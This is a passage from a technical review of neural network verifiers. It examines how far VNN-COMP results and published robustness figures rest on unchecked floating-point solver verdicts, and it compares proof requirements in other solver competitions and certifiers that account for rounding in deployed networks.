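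The real share is probably much lower, since α,β-CROWN uses MILPs only for "smaller networks". If that means networks with fewer than 100,000 parameters, four of the regular benchmarks qualify: ACAS Xu, safeNLP, SAT ReLU and Cersyve, which concerns safety certificates for controllers. α,β-CROWN had 628 safe verdicts on these, or 8% of the total for all tools. The cutoff is an assumption, and a higher one would include more benchmarks. But many of the 628 didn't need a MILP. PyRAT, which lists no MILP solver, had 481 safe verdicts on the same four benchmarks, including all 139 on ACAS Xu.

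α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum and NNV together account for 4,432 safe verdicts (59%), any of which may depend partly on a floating-point LP or MILP solver.

Verdicts reached without a solver are no easier to check. Bound propagation also rounds its results, often in single precision on a GPU, and its code can contain bugs, as the average-pooling case showed. In the 2025 tool descriptions, only PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, meaning that the tool's bounds account for rounding. In 2026 they limited the claim to CPUs and entered PyRAT on a machine with a GPU.

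### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 edition, whose results the organisers presented in July. Ladner and colleagues report 24,380 credited verdicts on the regular track, of which 13,202 (54%) were safe verdicts. α,β-CROWN won again, and 1,982 of its 3,164 verdicts (63%) were safe. The descriptions of three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright, now mention MILPs. Together these tools had 4,955 safe verdicts, so the upper limit on the share of safe verdicts that came from MILP solvers rose to 38%.

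The points for right and wrong answers stayed the same, but the organisers now test inputs without a tolerance. A counterexample that counts only because of the 10⁻⁴ tolerance on outputs still earns full points, but it no longer refutes other tools' safe verdicts as it did under the tolerant scoring of 2025.

This protects tools that correctly prove a property with a tiny margin. It also means that contradictory verdicts can both earn points, as happened on an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances. α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 safe verdicts and 16 violations, which covers every instance, but Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 violations. At least one instance therefore counted as both safe and unsafe, probably because of a near miss.

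On four regular benchmarks, including ViT, no tool got credit for a violation, so no tool could lose points for a wrong safe verdict. These benchmarks accounted for 1,681 (13%) of all credited safe verdicts and 401 (20%) of α,β-CROWN's.

The ViT results show how little a reader can then learn from the score. A tool called ACT got credit for safe verdicts on all 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, 111 for Vibecheck and fewer for the other tools. ACT may be much better at this kind of network, though on CIFAR100 it had only 35 safe verdicts to α,β-CROWN's 127. Its developers say that it compares its bounds with sampled runs of the network to detect errors. In 2023, Marabou also gave safe verdicts on every ViT instance, and these went unrefuted until researchers found them unsound. The rules gave ACT the top score on ViT and reduced α,β-CROWN's to 61.5, but removing ACT from that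 benchmark would not have changed the order of the other tools.

Vibecheck came second overall, and none of its 1,947 safe verdicts were penalized. Its developers wrote it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and call it "vibe-coded". The lack of penalties is encouraging, especially on benchmarks with many violations, but it shows only that no other tool refuted Vibecheck's answers. If Vibecheck produced proofs that an independent program could check, how its code was written would matter much less.

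NeuralSAT, one of the leading tools, received 86 penalties on safeNLP, which reduced its score on that benchmark to 0. If the penalized answers had scored zero instead, its overall score would have been about 1,814.7, just ahead of PyRAT's 1,813.6 and enough for third place. NeuralSAT had no penalties on this benchmark in 2025, so the stricter test of inputs may be the cause. Such a test can catch a defective unsafe verdict even when every other tool agrees with it, but the rules contain no equivalent test for safe verdicts.

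SobolBox had no credited safe verdicts on safeNLP in 2026, and its total on the regular track fell from 1,122 to 204.

### Proofs in other solver competitions

The SAT Competition, for programs that decide whether logical formulas can be true, is much stricter. In its main track, a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" must write a proof that a separate program accepts. That program can therefore catch a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer even if no other solver contradicts it. The competition for pseudo-Boolean solvers has offered categories in which solvers write proofs for the checker VeriPB.

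SMT-COMP, a competition for solvers that combine logic with arithmetic and other theories, lists five tracks for 2026. The model validation track checks the assignments that solvers give for satisfiable formulas, much as VNN-COMP checks counterexamples. In another track, solvers return unsat cores, which are subsets of the constraints that the solver reports as contradictory. Like Gurobi's inconsistent subsystems, these cores come without a proof. None of the five is a proof track, so VNN-COMP is not unusual in accepting some negative answers without a proof.

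Competitions for ordinary software verifiers also use validators, separate tools that check the evidence, called a witness, behind a verdict. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026), the report on SV-COMP, covers both kinds of tool, including an evaluation of three verifiers and one validator on 254 tasks for a new input format. A witness for a correct program typically contains hints, such as facts that hold each time a loop repeats, which the validator uses to rebuild the proof. This resembles APTP's approach.

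SAT solvers could adopt proofs more easily because most of them reason in similar ways and can share a format. The tools at VNN-COMP use bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, linear programs and MILPs. A common format would have to cover all of these or, like APTP, record so little that the checker has to repeat much of the work.

The organisers of VNN-COMP say in both the 2025 and 2026 reports that they eventually want to require proofs for safe verdicts, but they give no date. One obstacle is that checking proofs would add to the cost of the competition. Ladner and colleagues say that running so many tools on rented machines is already expensive, and the exact checker for Marabou's proofs took longer to run than Marabou itself. The organisers could start with benchmarks of small ReLU networks such as ACAS Xu, where proof-producing verifiers already work, and keep the present rules for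 the rest.

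## How far do published robustness figures rest on unchecked verdicts?

Papers usually summarize a verifier's results as verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and the verifier reports as robust. Researchers choose a distance ε, run the verifier once per test image and count the safe verdicts. With 10,000 test images, each safe verdict adds 0.01 percentage points.

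Counting the images with a counterexample gives a limit from the other side. These include images that the network mislabels without any change. If every verdict is right, the true robust accuracy lies between two numbers:

share of safe verdicts ≤ robust accuracy ≤ 100% − share with a counterexample

The gap between the upper and lower limits on robust accuracy consists of inputs on which the verifier timed out. Anyone can check the upper limit by running the network on the counterexamples, and an attack program can produce such a limit without a verifier. The lower limit, which a user needs for a guarantee, depends entirely on the verifier's safe verdicts.

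### The MIPVerify results

Tjeng and colleagues tested eleven combinations of network and ε, usually with a time limit of 1,200 seconds per image. They write that "certificates of robustness" prove the lower limit, but these certificates are only the solver's findings that a problem is infeasible. The table shows how the test images split for four of the combinations.

| Network | ε | Mislabelled unchanged | Other images with a counterexample | Safe verdict | Timeout |
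|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 4.18% | 10.18% | 69.19% | 16.45% |
| Digits, convolutional, trained on attacks | 0.1 | 0.96% | 3.25% | 92.79% | 3.00% |
| Digits, convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 0.4 | 26.13% | 22.85% | 51.02% | None |
| Colour photographs, 107,496 neurons | 8/255 | 72.93% | 4.36% | 22.40% | 0.31% |

For the network in the top row, 1,436 of the 10,000 test images have a counterexample, 6,919 have a safe verdict and 1,645 timed out. The counterexamples prove that the robust accuracy is at most 85.64%. Without the safe verdicts, these results would be consistent with a robust accuracy of zero. For the photograph network, checkable inputs are enough to decide 77% of the images, because the network misclassifies most of them even without any perturbation.

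The lower limit also depends on the method and the time allowed. An earlier verifier had proved robustness for 372 of the 1,645 images on which verification timed out, and counting them as verified would raise the verified accuracy from 69.19% to 72.91%.

Tjeng and colleagues name the solver (Gurobi 7.5.2), the processor and the memory, but no tolerances. They mention numerical trouble mainly as a cause of slow solving. In one experiment, they set the smallest 80% of the hidden layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the output layer's weights to zero. They expected this to help partly because the MILP would be smaller, and partly because coefficients of very different sizes cause numerical problems. Timeouts fell from 16.45% to 3.23%, and safe verdicts rose to 81.74%.

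A few wrong verdicts would hardly change such a figure. If 1% of the 6,919 safe verdicts were wrong, the verified accuracy would fall from 69.19% to 68.50%. But in five of the eleven combinations no image timed out, and Tjeng and colleagues call the result the "exact adversarial accuracy". That description is accurate only if every safe verdict is right. One of the five has 9,562 safe verdicts. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be only 38%. (The error rate here is an illustration, not an estimate.)

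Certificates for many of these verdicts might have been fairly small. In nine of the eleven combinations, Gurobi settled at least half of the images without branching. Each safe verdict among those images might need only one Farkas vector, plus proofs of the bounds and any cuts. Certificates for the one-hidden-layer network would be much larger, since Gurobi explored an average of 4,641 cases per image.

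### A count over 79 networks

In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers taken from the research literature. The verifiers' methods include bound propagation, linear programming and full MILP encodings. König tested 100 images per network and allowed an hour for each run. The table gives the results for plain ReLU networks at ε = 0.012, counting an instance as solved if at least one verifier in the group solved it.

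| Images | Verifiers | Instances | Unsafe | Safe | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Five on ordinary processors | 2,500 | 169 | 1,744 | 587 |
| Digits | Three on graphics chips | 2,500 | 128 | 2,180 | 192 |
| Colour photographs | Five on ordinary processors | 2,500 | 946 | 26 | 1,528 |
| Colour photographs | Three on graphics chips | 2,500 | 2,262 | 102 | 136 |

Safe verdicts make up more than 90% of the solved instances for digits and less than 5% for photographs. Studies that use the same ε but different networks can therefore differ widely in how much they depend on unchecked verdicts.

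König ran the processor-based tools through DNNV, which re-runs each counterexample on the network, but describes no corresponding check for safe verdicts. König notes that the right answers are generally unknown and that even leading verifiers sometimes disagree. Some of the tools do not return counterexamples by default, so König "treated these instance as unsat", where "these" apparently refers to the instances with conflicting answers. If so, an instance with a disputed answer and no counterexample counted as safe.

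The totals also don't show how often the two groups of tools disagreed. On the digit networks, the processor-based tools reported 169 violations and the graphics-chip tools reported 128. If both groups ran on the same 2,500 instances, the graphics-chip tools must have left at least 41 of the 169 unsolved or reported them as safe. Their 192 unsolved instances could account for all of these, but confirming that would require the verdicts for each instance.

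### Attacks that find nothing

People who rely on verified accuracies can point to three kinds of indirect evidence: attacks rarely contradict safe verdicts, different tools usually agree, and typical margins are much larger than rounding errors. Tjeng and colleagues' comparison of MIPVerify with projected gradient descent (PGD) provides some support for the first. PGD is an attack that starts at a random point in the allowed set and repeatedly changes the image to make a wrong label more likely. MIPVerify found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD found one, so PGD contradicted none of the roughly 80,000 safe verdicts across the eleven combinations.

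That makes a widespread error unlikely. If one safe verdict in 1,000 had been wrong and PGD could find a violation for a tenth of the affected images, PGD would have contradicted about eight verdicts. The researchers would presumably have investigated any contradiction before publication, though, so the published results show the verifier after any resulting repairs.

PGD also missed many violations that MIPVerify found. The table compares the two methods on four digit networks with the same architecture, each trained for the ε shown.

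| ε | Correctly labelled images with a counterexample | PGD missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 249 | 27 (11%) |
| 0.2 | 645 | 114 (18%) |
| 0.3 | 1,439 | 309 (21%) |
| 0.4 | 2,285 | 976 (43%) |

Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to fail when the nearest adversarial example was almost ε away from the original image. In such cases the allowed set probably contains only slight violations, which a small solver error can also hide. Attacks are therefore least reliable where rounding is most likely to produce a wrong safe verdict. Attacks with many restarts would do better, but such attacks still missed the counterexamples planted in SoundnessBench.

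### Tools that agree

Tjeng and colleagues also ran MIPVerify with two open-source solvers, Cbc and GLPK, on the network for which Gurobi had reached a verdict on every image at ε = 0.1.

| Solver | Images with a counterexample | Safe verdicts | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 438 | 9,562 | 0 |
| Cbc | 430 | 9,518 | 52 |
| GLPK | 350 | 9,270 | 380 |

These totals are compatible with complete agreement, but they don't prove it. Gurobi found counterexamples for at least eight images where Cbc found none. These images may be among Cbc's 52 timeouts or its safe verdicts. All three solvers also used MIPVerify's encoding, so they shared any errors in it.

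In König's study, most verdicts had support from a second tool. Of the 2,308 digit instances that the GPU tools solved, only 26 were solved by just one tool. For the CPU tools, the figure was 103 of 1,913. But the GPU tools have much in common. All three combine branch and bound with fast bounding methods, and two of them, α,β-CROWN and BaDNB, build on the same earlier framework.

Even tools with different bounding methods can give the same wrong answer. In a July 2026 workshop paper, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot ran several verifiers on nine instances of SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark with known answers, with the attacks that these tools normally try first switched off. α,β-CROWN, running its default bound propagation on a CPU, reported two false properties as safe. The GPU version of PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, gave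 the same two wrong verdicts. NeuralSAT and Marabou correctly reported both as unsafe.

At VNN-COMP 2025, α,β-CROWN gave no wrong answers on this benchmark. Tsao and Talbot point out that it used attacks and a MILP solver there, which could have hidden a fault in its default method.

Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong verdicts to rounding, but their test does not rule out a programming bug. When a network encodes a logical formula, an input that satisfies the formula may barely reach the required threshold, so a tiny error is enough to make the verifier miss it. Such inputs should be much rarer in ordinary image classifiers. Tsao and Talbot call their results preliminary, and nine instances are too few to estimate an error rate.

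Their separate evidence against Gurobi is weaker. Gurobi's solution to a system of equations with sines and cosines fell about 10⁻¹⁴ outside the range that an interval solver guaranteed to contain a true solution. Gurobi's documented tolerances allow much larger deviations, and Gurobi did not wrongly report infeasibility in this example.

### Margins and dual bounds

The argument from margins is plausible for ordinary networks. If the right label leads by at least 0.3 everywhere in the allowed set, a solver error of 10⁻⁴ doesn't affect the verdict. Jia and Rinard got their contradictions from images they had moved close to the boundary. But verified accuracy is only a tally of verdicts, so it doesn't show how many of them have small margins.

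The status "infeasible" doesn't show this either, but a dual bound on the right label's smallest lead does. Consider three images with safe verdicts:

| Solver's result | Error that would overturn the verdict |
|---|---|
| Dual bound of 0.3 on the smallest lead | More than 0.3 |
| Dual bound of 0.00002 on the smallest lead | More than 0.00002 |
| "Infeasible" | Unknown |

A verifier that only searches for violations can get similar information by requiring a margin. It can search for an input on which the right label leads by less than 0.01, instead of one on which that label loses the lead. If the solver reports that no such input exists, that verdict, if correct, means the right label leads by at least 0.01 throughout the set.

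Publishing the dual bound for each image would show how many verdicts have almost no margin, and researchers could re-solve or certify those first. The bounds need to be compared with a reference value, such as the typical difference between two labels' scores, because a network's designer can scale the scores arbitrarily.

A large dual bound makes ordinary rounding an unlikely source of error, but the bound is still unchecked solver output. A programming bug can produce a wrong bound of any size, and so can severe rounding, as in the networks that Zombori and colleagues designed.

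### Robustness of the network that actually runs

A certificate would remove the doubt about the solver, but only for the exact network it covers. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, verifiers analyse an ONNX translation of the trained network, so the verdict also depends on that translation. A product runs some version of the network in floating point.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, examined this last step. According to Murray's summary, it found that details such as the order of operations and mixed precision can make verifiers give misleading results for specially crafted networks. Even a verifier that allows for rounding can be wrong if the product computes differently from how the verifier models it. Because these networks were designed to mislead verifiers, they show that the guarantee can fail, but not how often it fails for ordinary networks.

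Murray's own certifier adds an allowance for rounding in the deployed network. It is not a MILP verifier. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the right label's lead over a rival can change per unit of distance from the test image. The exact network is robust if the lead at the image is greater than L·ε. To extend this to the deployed network, the certifier works in three steps:

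1. **Rule out overflow.** It bounds the size of the numbers in each layer to make sure that none exceeds the largest representable number.
2. **Bound the rounding error.** Before the first layer the error is zero. Each layer can amplify the error it receives by at most a factor α and adds new rounding error of at most β, so the bound becomes α·D + β, where D is the bound for the previous layer. β grows with the number of inputs to each neuron and with the coarseness of the number format.
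3. **Subtract the error from the lead.** The certifier requires

   lead at the image − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

   where E₁ covers rounding at the test image and E₂ covers rounding at any other allowed input.

For example, suppose L = 5, ε = 0.3 and E₁ + E₂ = 0.06. An image with a lead of 2 passes, because 2 − 1.5 − 0.06 = 0.44. An image with a lead of 1.55 fails, because 1.55 − 1.5 = 0.05, which is less than the rounding allowance of 0.06. The exact network is still provably robust at that image, but the certifier can't prove that the deployed network is.

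Murray tested the method on three networks that run in 32-bit floating point, with 10,000 images each. Here ε is the Euclidean distance between images, not a limit per pixel.

| Images | ε | Certified, exact network | Certified, deployed network | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 0.24 |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 1.49 |
| Colour photographs | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 27.22 |

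The losses are a rare measurement of how many verdicts are close. Only 24 images on the digit network passed the test for the exact network by less than the rounding allowance, compared with 2,722 on the photograph network. None of these images is a known failure. The allowance covers the worst case, and actual rounding errors are usually much smaller.

A less pessimistic version also runs the network on each test image in 64-bit precision, so it can largely measure the rounding error at that image instead of assuming the worst case. It still needs a worst-case bound on the error at the other allowed inputs, because nobody can run the network on all of them. With this version, the certified share for photographs fell from 35.95% to 25.57%, counting only correctly labelled images.

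The method could not certify any test images in 16-bit precision, where rounding matters most. Murray found that failures at distances large enough to be meaningful were easier to find at lower precision. A verified accuracy for the exact network is therefore a particularly poor guide to a product that runs the network in a compressed format.

The certifier also rejected all the test cases that Murray had built to fool certifiers for exact networks. There were at least 30 for each of eight combinations of network and number format. Murray developed the mathematical proofs with ChatGPT and Claude Code and checked them with the proof assistant Rocq. The certifier itself is a Python program that Murray audited by hand, so users still have to trust its code.

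A MILP verifier could use the same kind of error bound. Suppose a checked dual bound shows that the exact network's lead is at least m throughout the allowed set, and rounding can change the lead by at most E₂. Then the deployed network gives the right label whenever m is greater than E₂. E₁ isn't needed, because m already applies to the exact network at every allowed input. Dual bounds can therefore also be used to account for the deployed network's errors, whereas a status of "infeasible" doesn't show whether the lead is greater than E₂.

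Several tools already round their bounds outwards, but they do not all guard against the same errors.

| Tool | Rounding in the verifier | Rounding in the deployed network | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | Covered for the initial intervals, not for Gurobi's results | Not covered | Final verdict depends on Gurobi |
| PyRAT on an ordinary processor | Covered | Not covered | Slow |
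| JET | Covered, also on graphics chips | Not covered | Early prototype |
| ERAN | Covered | Covered | Cannot settle every case |
| FMIPVerify | Depends on the MILP solver | Covered | Tested on images of 7 × 7 pixels |
| Murray's certifier | Covered by exact fractions | Covered for standard floating-point arithmetic | Only fully connected ReLU networks |

Tsao and Talbot show how much outward rounding can slow a verifier. Using it on an ordinary processor, PyRAT solved one of their nine instances within the five-minute limit, partly because switching the processor's rounding mode takes time. Their own solver, JET, gave no wrong answers, but it solved only two instances, both unsafe, so the test provides no evidence about its safe verdicts.

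Software verifiers, which analyse the program code that runs the network, had limited success on the 912 tasks in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. In their basic configurations, ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones but ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks, while PeSCo reported 34 programs as safe, 10 of them wrongly. When the researchers added models of mathematical functions based on the MUSL library, 27 of PeSCo's 46 safe verdicts were wrong.
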